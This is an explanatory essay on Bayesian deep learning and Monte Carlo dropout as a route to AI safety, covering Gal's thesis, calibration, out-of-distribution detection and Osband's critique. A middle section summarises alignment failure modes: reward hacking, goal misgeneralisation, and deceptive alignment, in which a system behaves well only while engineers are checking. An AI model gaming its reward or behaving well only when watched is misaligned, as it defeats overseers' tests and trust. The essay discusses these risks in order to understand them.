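# Bayesian deep learning and uncertainty estimation as a British route into AI safety

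## What uncertainty estimation is, and what AI safety researchers fear

In machine learning, uncertainty estimation means measuring how far to rely on a model's prediction. Most neural networks, the layered statistical models behind current AI, don't provide a reliable measure of this. Bayesian deep learning tries to supply one by applying approximate Bayesian inference, which updates probabilities from data, to deep neural networks. From about 2015, research groups at Cambridge, and then at Oxford, built practical methods for this and argued that the methods would make AI safer. In the same years, other researchers were listing ways capable AI systems might go wrong, such as gaming the measure of their success or deceiving the people in charge of them. Both groups worried about systems that make mistakes with full confidence in unfamiliar conditions. It is much less clear how far their concerns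 overlapped beyond that.

### A dog-breed classifier shown a cat

Yarin Gal (2016), in *The Importance of Knowing What We Don't Know*, the opening chapter of his Cambridge doctoral thesis, imagines a website where users upload photographs of their pets and a network trained on labelled pictures of dogs identifies the breed. If somebody uploads a cat, the network still returns a breed of dog, because it has no other possible outputs. Gal wanted it to return the breed with a warning that the picture lay outside its training data. Mislabelling a cat does little harm, but the same thing can happen when a medical scan shows a structure absent from the diagnostic system's training data, or when a self-driving car encounters a road scene new to it.

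The last step of a classifier, the softmax, exponentiates each raw score and divides by the total, which gives positive numbers that add up to one. People often read the largest as the network's confidence, which Gal calls erroneous. Training determines the raw scores only near the training data. Further out, the fitted function continues along whatever slope it happened to have, so the scores can grow very large, and the softmax turns a large lead of one score over the others into near-certainty. With two classes, a lead of 10 becomes a probability of 0.99995. The network can therefore easily give the cat a more confident label than an ordinary spaniel.

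The remedy, in principle, is to keep track of all the functions that fit the training data about equally well. These functions agree near the data but diverge far from it. For example, one might put "terrier" ahead by 10 and another might put it behind by 10, so the average of the two resulting probabilities is 0.5. Gal shows the same effect on the record of atmospheric carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii. At a point far beyond the end of the record, a standard network predicts an unreasonable value with confidence. The probabilistic model also predicts an unreasonable value, but with wide error bars. The error bars don't improve the prediction, so they help only if a person or another part of the system acts on them.

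### From one set of weights to a distribution over weights

What a network computes depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Ordinary training ends with a single value for each weight, a point estimate. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights in place of one fixed value for each. *The Language of Uncertainty*, the next chapter of Gal's thesis, sets out the standard construction. It begins with a prior, $p(\omega)$, which expresses how plausible each setting $\omega$ of the weights is before any data arrive. The likelihood, $p(Y \mid X, \omega)$, is the probability that a network with those weights assigns to the observed labels $Y$, given the training inputs $X$. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the result, which gives the posterior, the distribution over weights after the data have been taken into account:

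$$p(\omega \mid X, Y) = \frac{p(Y \mid X, \omega)\, p(\omega)}{p(Y \mid X)}$$

To predict the label $y^*$ of a new input $x^*$, the Bayesian averages over every setting of the weights, each counted in proportion to its posterior probability. The average is the predictive distribution:

$$p(y^* \mid x^*, X, Y) = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, \omega)\, p(\omega \mid X, Y)\, d\omega$$

Suppose the weights have only two possible settings, A and B, each with a prior probability of one half. A assigned probability 0.8 to the training labels, and B assigned them 0.2. The posterior is then 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. On a new photograph, A gives "terrier" a probability of 0.9 and B gives it 0.3, so the predictive probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. A point estimate would use only A and report 0.9.

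For a real network, the sum over two settings becomes an integral with one dimension for each weight, which nobody can solve exactly. Researchers usually find a simpler distribution close to the posterior, draw several weight settings from it, and average their predictions. *Logit Disagreement* (Raina, 2025) does this to detect unfamiliar images. The main difficulty is getting a good enough approximation with an amount of computation that is practical for a large network.

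### Ignorance and noise

Epistemic uncertainty in a prediction comes from not knowing which model is right, and more data can reduce it. A sharp photograph of a rare breed that hardly appears in the training set should produce this kind. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. A photograph so blurred that two experts would disagree about it should produce aleatoric uncertainty, and another million blurred photographs would not reduce it. The boundary between the two kinds depends on what one holds fixed. Gal declined to call aleatoric uncertainty "irreducible" because a better camera would reduce it.

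The standard way to separate the two uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities $p_k$ the entropy is $-\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, in units of bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. The entropy of the predictive distribution then splits exactly in two:

$$H[y \mid x, D] = \mathbb{E}_{p(\omega \mid D)}\big[H[y \mid x, \omega]\big] + I[y, \omega \mid x, D]$$

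Here $D$ stands for the training data. The first term on the right, the expected entropy, is the average uncertainty in the predictions of individual weight settings, which researchers interpret as aleatoric. The remaining term is the mutual information between the label and the weights. It measures how much we would expect to learn about which weights are right from seeing the true label, and researchers interpret it as epistemic.

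Suppose two equally probable models are choosing between "terrier" and "spaniel". If both give each breed 50%, their averaged prediction is 50/50. It is also 50/50 if one gives "terrier" 100% and the other gives "spaniel" 100%. Total entropy is 1 bit in both cases, but a label is informative only in the second, where the models disagree.

| Probability of "terrier" from each model | Total entropy (bits) | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
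|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the bottom row, the two models agree completely and show no uncertainty of any kind, whether the animal is a terrier or a cat. Mutual information measures disagreement only among the sampled models, so it does not detect errors that they all share.

The usable form of this split came from Cambridge, before deep learning adopted it. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) wanted to choose which unlabelled examples were worth paying a person to label. The obvious criterion was the expected fall in the entropy of the posterior over the parameters, but that entropy is very hard to compute in many dimensions, and the calculation needs a new posterior for every possible label of every candidate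 example. This expected fall is the mutual information between the parameters and the label. Because mutual information is symmetrical, Houlsby and colleagues could calculate it from the entropies of the labels alone, using the posterior they already had. They called the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) describes the entropy split as widely applied in machine learning.

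The names for the two terms came later and imply more than the mathematics supports. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) trace the labels to work by Gal and his co-authors in 2016 and 2017, and object that the field uses each word for several quantities. "Aleatoric", for instance, has referred to quantities that can coincide but generally do not: the noise in the training data, the noise in the test data, the expected entropy in the formula above, and the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited further data.

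A coin illustrates the objection. A model that starts with every possible bias equally plausible predicts 50/50 for the first toss. Its total entropy is 1 bit, which splits into an expected entropy of 0.72 bits and a mutual information of 0.28 bits. Unlimited tosses would remove the whole bit of uncertainty if the coin has two heads, but none of it if the coin is fair. The formula gives 0.28 in both cases because it uses only the model's current beliefs. Bickford Smith and colleagues at Oxford ran simple models of this sort on up to 1,000 data points and found that the estimate could be very inaccurate when data were few and improved as data accumulated. They still think BALD is useful for choosing examples to label, where the short run is what counts. They advise anyone deploying a model to check it against the outside world, because its own uncertainty does not reliably show whether people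 can trust it. The objection seems right, and it matters most for safety, where the inputs of interest are the ones with the least data.

### Scoring an uncertainty estimate

Calibration is one such outside check: agreement between stated confidence and the share of predictions that are right. In the definition that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use, a perfectly calibrated classifier that makes 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8 gets 80 of them right, and the same holds at every other level of confidence. To measure the shortfall they sort $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, compare average confidence with accuracy inside each bin $B_m$, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. The result is the expected calibration error:

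$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\, \big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

If a classifier makes only 100 predictions, all at 90% confidence, and 70 are right, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2, and so is the expected calibration error. If it makes another 300 predictions at 60% confidence and 180 are right, the expected error falls to 0.05, although the 90% predictions are as overconfident as before. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any confidence bin, which stays at 0.2 in this example.

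A well-calibrated model can still be uninformative. If 30% of the uploads to the dog website are Labradors, a program that answers "Labrador, 30%" to every photograph is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling which photographs show Labradors. Calibration is also defined relative to a particular distribution of data, so a model that is calibrated on one distribution may not be calibrated on another.

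Such a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use is called distribution shift. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the attempt to flag inputs that differ from the training data, such as a cat shown to a model trained on dogs. A detector gives every input a score, often an uncertainty estimate, and flags those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more cats but also wrongly flags more dogs. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the share of cats caught against the share of dogs wrongly flagged. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) describes this area as the probability that a random out-of-distribution input scores higher than a random in-distribution one, with ties counting one half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

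Suppose three dogs score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two cats score 0.5 and 0.9. The cat scores higher in five of the six possible cat-dog pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would leave it unchanged, so a good AUROC is no evidence of calibration. AUROC also ignores how rare the cats are, a weakness that Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) point out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. If one upload in a thousand is a cat, a detector that catches 90% of cats and flags 5% of dogs raises about 55 false alarms for each cat it catches, and the people reviewing the alarms will probably stop reading them.

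### What alignment researchers feared

AI alignment is the effort to get AI systems to pursue what their designers intend. In 2016, the year of Gal's thesis, six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley tried to turn a rather speculative debate about alignment into practical experiments. Their paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), listed five problems that could lead to accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour from poorly designed systems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), which tests parts of the list against real cases, still describes the original paper as commonly cited.

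Their running example is a robot that cleans offices. It learns by reinforcement learning, using trial and error to increase a numerical reward. In two of the five problems, the designers have written down the wrong reward. The robot may knock over a vase because the reward never mentioned vases, which is a negative side effect. Or it may engage in reward hacking, getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes. Amodei and colleagues trace some reward hacking to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking its purpose once it becomes a target. If offices have always been cleaner when more bleach was used, a robot rewarded for using bleach may pour it down the drain.

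In scalable oversight, the designers can recognise good work but lack the resources to check it often. The robot should throw out a stray sweet wrapper and put aside a stray phone without asking about every object in the building. The remaining two problems arise during learning, even with the right reward. Safe exploration means experimenting with mops without ever putting a wet one in an electrical socket. Robustness to distributional shift means that a robot trained in one setting recognises when it is in another. For example, a robot that has never encountered pets should not try to wash the office pets with soap.

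"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" included distribution shift in its early list of problems, alongside reward hacking, and parts of its discussion describe what uncertainty estimation tries to provide. Amodei and colleagues wanted a model that often performs well on unfamiliar data and "knows when it is performing badly", so that it can act cautiously or call for a human. They worried about silent failures, such as an agent overloading a power grid because it wrongly but confidently perceives a shortage in one region. One experiment they proposed was to train a speech recogniser on a standard dataset and get well-calibrated results on noisy and accented speech. In their section on safe exploration, they also cited the Cambridge method for reading uncertainty from dropout, which they thought might help estimate how unsure an agent should be about its future reward.

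Amodei and colleagues list distribution shift and reward hacking together, but they are different problems. In their scheme, distribution shift affects a system that has the correct objective and would behave correctly if its beliefs were perfect. A wrong objective leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". Epistemic uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate, so it can fall to zero while reward hacking continues. The robot with its eyes closed may predict its next reward perfectly. Amodei and colleagues briefly mention a different proposal, which is to limit side effects by making the system uncertain about which reward its designers meant. In his thesis, Gal distinguished his own sense of AI safety from work on reward hacking.

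Two further fears do not appear under their present names among the five problems. The first, goal misgeneralisation, occurs when a system in new conditions competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. For example, a robot might be trained to throw away rubbish in offices where everything on the floor is rubbish. It would earn the same reward if it learned to clear the floor instead. In an office where people keep their bags beside their desks, a robot that had learned to clear the floor would skilfully throw the bags away. The distribution has shifted, but the robot may still correctly label each bag as a bag, with a well-calibrated confidence of 99%.

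Deceptive alignment is when a model behaves well in training because it knows it is being trained, while holding other goals. If the floor-clearing robot could work out that engineers retrain any robot that bins a bag, it would have a reason to leave bags alone while the engineers were checking. Deceptive alignment requires much more of a system than reward hacking does, because the system must understand something about its own training and have a plan that extends beyond it. If it happened, good behaviour in tests would no longer be much evidence of how the system would behave afterwards.

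These fears stem from the difficulty of overseeing systems more capable than their overseers. In the 2016 version of the problem, the obstacle was limited time, since a person who had time to look could tell the wrapper from the phone. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for systems at or above the level of highly skilled people, starts from the premise that supervision gets harder as the gap in capability widens. More time may not close that gap, because a judge who cannot follow a proof can reward only the proofs that look convincing. Shah and colleagues therefore plan to use AI systems for part of the oversight.

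Shah and colleagues also distinguish mistakes from misalignment. A system makes a mistake when it causes harm without knowing that it will, and it is misaligned when it knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. They use "knowingly" broadly enough to cover a bias picked up in training. Their example of a mistake is an agent running a power grid that burns out a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. This is very close to the grid failure that Amodei and colleagues had classed as distribution shift nine years earlier. Shah and colleagues' example of misalignment is a system whose confident answers pass human scrutiny although it knows they are false. They leave mistakes out of their plan because they think testing and other ordinary engineering practice can deal with most of them, and that severe harm from them is much less likely. They include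 uncertainty estimation as one technique that could strengthen the defences against misalignment.

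## Bayesian neural networks and dropout, 1992 to 2016

The Bayesian neural network is much older than the Cambridge work of 2015. Gal's thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016), traces the idea to AT&T Bell Laboratories in the late 1980s. David MacKay turned it into a working method in 1992 at the California Institute of Technology, before he moved to Cambridge. He trained a network in the ordinary way to find one good setting of the weights, then fitted a Gaussian, or bell curve, around that setting. The Gaussian was narrow in directions where changing the weights quickly worsened the fit and wide in directions where it made little difference. MacKay also estimated the evidence, the denominator $p(Y \mid X)$ in Bayes' rule, for networks of different sizes. Networks with higher evidence tended to do better on new data, so the evidence could guide the choice of size, though it could mislead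 if the prior was unsuitable.

Radford Neal, in his 1995 thesis at Toronto, doubted that a single Gaussian, or bell curve, could describe the posterior of a network with many weights. He instead sampled from the posterior using a simulation method called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and could not reproduce some of MacKay's results. Gal attributes this to errors in MacKay's approximation. Neal also showed that a network with one hidden layer and Gaussian priors on its weights becomes a Gaussian process as the number of hidden units grows without limit. This happens because the output is a sum of many small, independent random contributions, and such sums tend towards a Gaussian.

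### Gaussian processes and their cost

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. The user chooses a covariance function $k(x, x')$, which sets how strongly the values at two inputs should resemble each other. Carl Rasmussen, who co-wrote the standard textbook (2006), and Zoubin Ghahramani, who supervised Gal's doctorate, made Cambridge a centre for this work.

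The attraction is that one can write down the uncertainty exactly. After $N$ noisy observations, the variance of the function at a new input $x^*$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x^*)] = k(x^*, x^*) - k_*^\top \left(K + \tau^{-1} I\right)^{-1} k_*$$

Here $K$ is the $N \times N$ matrix of covariances between training inputs, $k_*$ lists the covariances between the new input and each training input, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\tau$ is the precision, or one divided by the noise variance. The first term is the uncertainty before any data are observed, and the second is the reduction due to the data. If the prior variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.25, and there is a single observation, the variance at the observed input falls from 1 to 0.2. It falls only to 0.8 at an input whose covariance with the observed input is 0.5, and stays at 1 where the covariance is zero. Such a model does what Gal wanted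 of the dog classifier, provided that the covariance function gives a cat and a dog a low covariance.

Inverting the matrix $K$ is difficult for large datasets. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) state in the appendix to *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that the computation required is proportional to $N^3$, so doubling the data multiplies it by eight. For 60,000 images, the size of a small benchmark, $K$ has 3.6 billion entries. For a million images it has a trillion, which take up eight terabytes at double precision. Approximations existed, including one from 2005 in which Edward Snelson and Ghahramani replaced the full dataset with a smaller set of invented points. But Gaussian processes did best on small problems with few input dimensions. PILCO, which Marc Deisenroth and Rasmussen published in 2011, used a Gaussian process to learn control tasks from very few trials, and the computation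 it required grew with the cube of the number of trials.

Neural networks could handle large problems, but their Bayesian versions were awkward to use. In 1993 Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp gave each weight an independent Gaussian, which ignores any relation between weights, and their calculation worked only for networks with one hidden layer. Alex Graves extended the method to large networks and datasets in 2011, but it still performed badly. Storing a mean and a variance for every weight also doubles the number of parameters. Gal thought engineers would not give up architectures they had already tuned or adopt techniques that were hard to explain, so he looked for a way to get uncertainty estimates from something they were already doing.

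### Dropout as a distribution over weights

Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout in 2012 to stop networks from memorising their training data. At each training step, the program switches off randomly chosen units by setting their outputs to zero. The program ordinarily keeps every unit on when making a prediction, and scales the weights down to compensate.

The argument of Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, begins with a change of viewpoint. Switching off a unit has the same effect as setting to zero all the weights that lead out of it. If $M$ is a layer's matrix of trained weights and $z$ is a list of random zeros and ones, each equal to one with keep probability $p$, then a pass with dropout uses the weights

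$$W = \mathrm{diag}(z)\, M$$

$\mathrm{diag}(z)$ is a matrix with the list $z$ on its diagonal, so multiplying by it keeps or deletes whole rows of $M$. Every new draw of $z$ gives a new set of weights. A network with dropout therefore already has a probability distribution over its weights, $q(\omega)$, and training adjusts that distribution by adjusting $M$.

The next question is whether training moves $q$ towards the posterior. Variational inference, the method that Hinton and van Camp had used in an early form, chooses the member of a simple family of distributions that lies closest to the posterior. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The posterior is unknown, but the divergence from it splits into manageable parts:

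$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\omega \mid X,Y)\big) = \log p(Y \mid X) - \int q(\omega) \log p(Y \mid X, \omega)\, d\omega + \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\omega)\big)$$

The first term on the right does not involve $q$, so one can ignore it. The integral rewards weights that explain the data, and the last term penalises distributions that are far from the prior.

Gal and Ghahramani estimate the integral by drawing one set of weights for each training example, which is exactly what a training pass with dropout does. If the noise in the data is Gaussian with precision $\tau$, the negative log-likelihood of an example is $\frac{\tau}{2}\|y_n - \hat y_n\|^2$ plus a constant, where $\hat y_n$ is the network's output. For the penalty they take a Gaussian prior with variance $1/l^2$ on each weight. The length-scale $l$ expresses how smooth the function should be, and a larger $l$ means smaller weights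 and a smoother function. The divergence from this prior is then approximately $\frac{p\,l^2}{2}\|M\|^2$ for each layer. Dividing everything by $\tau N$ gives, for a single layer,

$$\mathcal{L}(M) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \tfrac{1}{2}\|y_n - \hat y_n\|^2 + \frac{p\, l^2}{2 \tau N}\,\|M\|^2$$

Practitioners already minimised this quantity. Its first part is the average squared error with dropout switched on, and its second has the form of weight decay, a standard penalty $\lambda \|M\|^2$ on large weights. The two procedures coincide when $\lambda = p\,l^2 / (2\tau N)$. Gal concluded in the thesis that "a network already trained with dropout is a Bayesian NN".

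The derivation does not fully support that sentence. The estimate of the integral is unbiased, but the penalty matches only approximately, when the layer has many units. The KL divergence between dropout's distribution and a Gaussian prior is also infinite, because dropout puts lumps of probability on particular weight values, such as exactly zero, while a Gaussian gives any single value a probability of zero. Gal and Ghahramani got round this by replacing each lump with a very narrow Gaussian. In *Deep Insights*, the sixth chapter of his thesis, Gal acknowledges that the bound on the evidence loosens without limit as those Gaussians narrow. He also found a prior, defined on a finite set of values, for which the match is exact, though there is little other reason to choose it.

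The same derivation links the network to a deep Gaussian process, a stack of Gaussian processes in which each feeds the next. The covariance function at each layer depends on the nonlinearity, the simple function that each unit applies to its input. The choice of nonlinearity therefore also determines how the uncertainty behaves far from the data.

### Mean and variance from repeated passes

To use the distribution, one leaves dropout on after training and runs the same input through the network $T$ times. This is Monte Carlo dropout. For a single numerical output, with $\hat y_t$ the result of pass $t$, the estimates are

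$$\mathbb{E}[y^*] \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat y_t, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[y^*] \approx \tau^{-1} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat y_t^{\,2} - \mathbb{E}[y^*]^2$$

Others had averaged the passes before. The variance was the new part. If five passes return 2.0, 2.4, 1.8, 2.2 and 2.6, the mean is 2.2 and the spread contributes a variance of 0.08. The term $\tau^{-1}$ adds the noise in the data, and rearranging the condition on weight decay gives its size:

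$$\tau = \frac{p\, l^2}{2 N \lambda}$$

With a keep probability of 0.9, a length-scale of 1, a thousand training examples and a weight decay of 0.000045, the precision is 10 and the noise variance is 0.1. The total variance is then 0.18, and the standard deviation is about 0.42. If the engineer collects another thousand examples and leaves the weight decay alone, the formula halves the precision, as though the measurements had become noisier. To keep the noise estimate the same, the engineer must make the weight decay inversely proportional to the amount of data. In software that leaves out the factor of one half in the squared error, the 2 in the formula disappears as well, and anyone who keeps it gets a noise variance wrong by a factor of two.

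In this version, the noise term is the same for every input, so any difference in variance between a familiar input and an unfamiliar one comes from how much the predictions vary between passes. For classification, one averages the probability vectors from the passes and calculates the entropy or mutual information from them.

### Four experiments

Gal and Ghahramani tested the method in four settings. In the first, they trained networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units on about 200 data points from the Mauna Loa carbon dioxide record, then extrapolated beyond the end of the record. None of the models, including a Gaussian process with a common covariance function, predicted the seasonal cycle. As in the thesis example, the ordinary network was confidently wrong far from the data, while Monte Carlo dropout was also wrong but gave a wide uncertainty band. They used 1,000 passes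 to draw smooth plots but thought 10 were enough for a reasonable estimate.

The width of the uncertainty band depended on the nonlinearity. With rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, the band kept growing with distance from the data. With hyperbolic tangent units, which level off at both ends, it stayed bounded, and the plot magnified it to make it visible. The theory predicts this difference, but it is less reassuring for anyone who wants a warning of unfamiliar inputs, because two networks trained on the same data can differ greatly in how uncertain they become about the same input.

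The second experiment used LeNet, a small image classifier, trained on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. Gal and Ghahramani gave it twelve images of a single digit 1, each rotated further than the last, and made 100 passes for each. The network labelled the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. Around the change from 1 to 5, the softmax output for a class varied over almost the whole range from 0 to 1, so the label differed between passes even where individual passes gave one label a high probability. Gal and Ghahramani suggested asking a person to label such an image. The experiment illustrates the method, but it follows one digit and does not measure how often a large spread accompanies an error.

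The quantitative evidence came from ten regression datasets, ranging from 308 examples to 515,345. Gal and Ghahramani compared dropout with Graves's variational method and with probabilistic backpropagation, which José Miguel Hernández-Lobato and Ryan Adams had developed in 2015 specifically to capture uncertainty. The comparison used root mean squared error, a measure of the typical size of a mistake, and test log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability density that a model gives to the true value. Log-likelihood falls if a model's error bars are too wide, and falls further if they are narrow around a wrong answer.

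| Dataset | Examples | Error, probabilistic backpropagation | Error, dropout | Log-likelihood, probabilistic backpropagation | Log-likelihood, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 506 | 3.01 | 2.97 | −2.57 | −2.46 |
| Concrete strength | 1,030 | 5.67 | 5.23 | −3.16 | −3.04 |
| Protein structure | 45,730 | 4.73 | 4.36 | −2.97 | −2.89 |
| Yacht hydrodynamics | 308 | 1.02 | 1.11 | −1.63 | −1.55 |
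| Song release year | 515,345 | 8.879 | 8.849 | −3.603 | −3.588 |

Dropout had the highest log-likelihood on all ten datasets. On Boston housing, the gain was 0.11, so dropout gave the true prices about 12% more probability density, taking the geometric average over houses. The improvements in error were less consistent. Dropout tied on two datasets at the reported precision and did worse on the yacht dataset, and the Boston difference of 0.04 is small compared with standard errors of nearly 0.2. A network trained on the Boston data without dropout had a log-likelihood of −2.59, so most of the log-likelihood gain on that dataset probably came from dropout.

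These were good results for a method that needed almost no new code. But Gal and Ghahramani formed each test set by splitting a dataset at random, so the test examples resembled the training examples, and the benchmarks measured only whether the error bars were sensible on familiar data. The paper's only evidence about unfamiliar data was the carbon dioxide curve and the rotated digit.

The last experiment used reinforcement learning. A simulated agent with nine simple "eyes" and five possible actions moved around a flat world, gaining reward for reaching red circles and losing it for touching green ones. The usual method, epsilon-greedy search, takes the action that looks best but occasionally picks a random one. Gal and Ghahramani instead made one random dropout pass before each action and took whatever looked best in that pass. This approximates Thompson sampling, a rule from 1933 that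 chooses actions according to the probability that they are best, so an agent experiments more where its estimates are less certain. The dropout agent passed an average reward of 1 within 25 batches of training after the initial random moves, while epsilon-greedy search needed 175. The dropout agent stopped improving after about 1,000 batches because, Gal and Ghahramani explained, it was still sampling random moves when it would have done better to use what it had learned.

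### Spread that does not respond to data

An agent's uncertainty should disappear once it has seen enough data. Ian Osband argued in *Risk versus Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016) that dropout at a fixed rate does not achieve this. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer gave a short proof in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). If every example in a dataset is copied a thousand times, the average loss for any setting of the weights does not change, so with the same penalty the best weights and the distribution of dropout outputs do not change either. The network is therefore as uncertain after a thousand observations that agree as it is after one.

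The proof holds the weight decay fixed, whereas Gal's formula makes it shrink as data accumulate. This difference doesn't rescue the method, as a model with a single weight and no weight decay shows. Suppose the true slope is 1, every input is 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and, for simplicity, the labels average exactly 1. With a keep probability of 0.5, the output is the weight $m$ in half of the passes and 0 in the other half. Only the first half depend on $m$, so training fits $m$ to those passes and arrives at 1. The predictions are then 1 and 0 in equal numbers, with a mean of 0.5 instead of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, whether there are 10 examples or 10,000. Exact Bayesian inference with a flat prior on the slope would give the right mean and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ examples.

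Real networks have many units, which helps. Suppose the prediction is the sum of contributions from 100 weights, each with an input of 1 and its own random switch. If the weights are all equal, their best value is 1/50.5, or about 0.02. The mean prediction then rises to 0.99 and the spread falls to about 0.1.

| Training examples | Exact posterior deviation | Dropout spread, one weight | Dropout spread, 100 weights |
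|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The size of the network and the dropout rate set the spread, and the amount of data does not affect it. The 100-weight model is overconfident by a factor of three with ten examples and underconfident by a factor of ten with 10,000.

The model is deliberately simple, and its inputs are all identical. In a deep network, training can arrange the weights so that different random passes agree near the data and disagree elsewhere, as happened with the carbon dioxide record. Gal made the related point in the thesis that fixed randomness in one layer can still produce predictions of any variance, because the later layers reshape it. The spread of predictions can therefore carry information about where the data lie, though Osband objects that it carries little about how many data points there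 are.

This weakness hinders exploration. An appendix to *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* tests agents on grid worlds of increasing size, where the number of attempts needed by an agent that explores through occasional random moves doubles with every added step. Osband and colleagues tuned the dropout rate and tried choosing new units to drop at every step or once per episode, but dropout still failed to scale to large grids. They preferred an ensemble of separately trained networks, each with a fixed random function added to its output. Training brings the networks' predictions together where there are data, and the random functions keep the predictions different elsewhere.

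Their second objection would apply even to exact Bayesian inference. Suppose one situation always leads to another, and the agent is unsure what the later situation is worth. It should be equally unsure about the earlier one. But if it learns the earlier value by minimising squared error against independent samples of the later value, the best fit is the average with no spread, so the agent loses its uncertainty about the earlier situation. Gal and Ghahramani had trained their agent with a loss of this kind, so its quick learning in their small world is weak evidence that its uncertainty was sound.

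### Learning the dropout rate

Gal had already warned in his thesis that good uncertainty estimates require tuning the dropout rate, for example by training networks at several rates and comparing them on held-out data. This takes a lot of computation for a large vision model, and it is impossible for an agent whose dataset grows as it acts, because each new episode would require retraining from scratch. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) replied to Osband with *Concrete Dropout*, a method that lets the network learn the dropout rate along with its weights.

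The derivation already implied an objective for learning the dropout rate. When the rate is fixed, one can drop a term of the KL divergence that depends only on $p$. When it is free, the penalty for a layer with $K$ input units includes $-K\,H(p)$, where $H(p)$ is the entropy of one random switch, taken with natural logarithms. This entropy is largest at $p = 0.5$, so the penalty pulls the rate towards one half, more strongly in layers with more input units. The errors that dropout causes on the training data push the rate down. Since the whole penalty carries a factor of $1/N$, its influence should shrink as the number of training examples $N$ grows, and the dropout rate should fall to zero. *Deep Insights* proves this for linear regression, under mild conditions.

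One obstacle remained. Training adjusts a quantity by measuring how the loss responds to a small change in it, and a switch that is either 0 or 1 does not change smoothly with its probability. Gal and colleagues replaced the switch with a number between 0 and 1:

$$\tilde z = \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{1}{t}\left[\log \frac{p}{1-p} + \log \frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right)$$

The sigmoid function maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $u$ is a random number drawn uniformly from that range. A small temperature $t$ keeps $\tilde z$ close to 0 or 1 most of the time, so it behaves like a switch but varies smoothly with $p$. Adding this took about 20 lines of code.

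They tested it on data from the line $y = 2x + 8$ with noise of standard deviation 1, using networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. The learned dropout rates were close to 0.5 in every layer with ten data points, and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. The epistemic uncertainty also fell, and the noise estimate approached its true value. This answers the narrow form of the objection, because the spread now responds to the amount of data.

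Osband and colleagues noted that the method does not guarantee how fast its uncertainty shrinks or how close it stays to exact inference. In the one-weight model, the learned dropout rate is $1/(1 + e^{N/2})$, which is 0.007 for ten examples. The spread is then 0.08, where the exact answer is 0.32. With 100 examples it is practically zero, where the exact answer is 0.1. A learned rate therefore makes this model's uncertainty far too small, whereas a fixed rate leaves it far too large once data are plentiful. The effect was much milder in the large networks in the experiment, presumably because their size strengthens the pull of the dropout rate towards one half.

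In one set of experiments in *Deep Insights*, dropout rates that scored better on the variational objective also gave better log-likelihood on test data. With a different assumption about the noise, a rate of 0.5 scored better on the objective than no dropout but did worse on the test data. Gal called this result "perplexing" and offered several possible explanations, including that the variational bound was too loose to guide the choice of dropout rate.

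### Gaps between clusters of data

Variational inference tends to understate uncertainty because the KL divergence it minimises penalises $q$ heavily for putting probability where the posterior has none, but only lightly for missing places where the posterior has some. In his thesis, Gal mentions this among the difficulties of the approach, along with the computation needed for repeated passes and the lack of calibration, and adds that the understatement "does not seem to be of real concern in practice".

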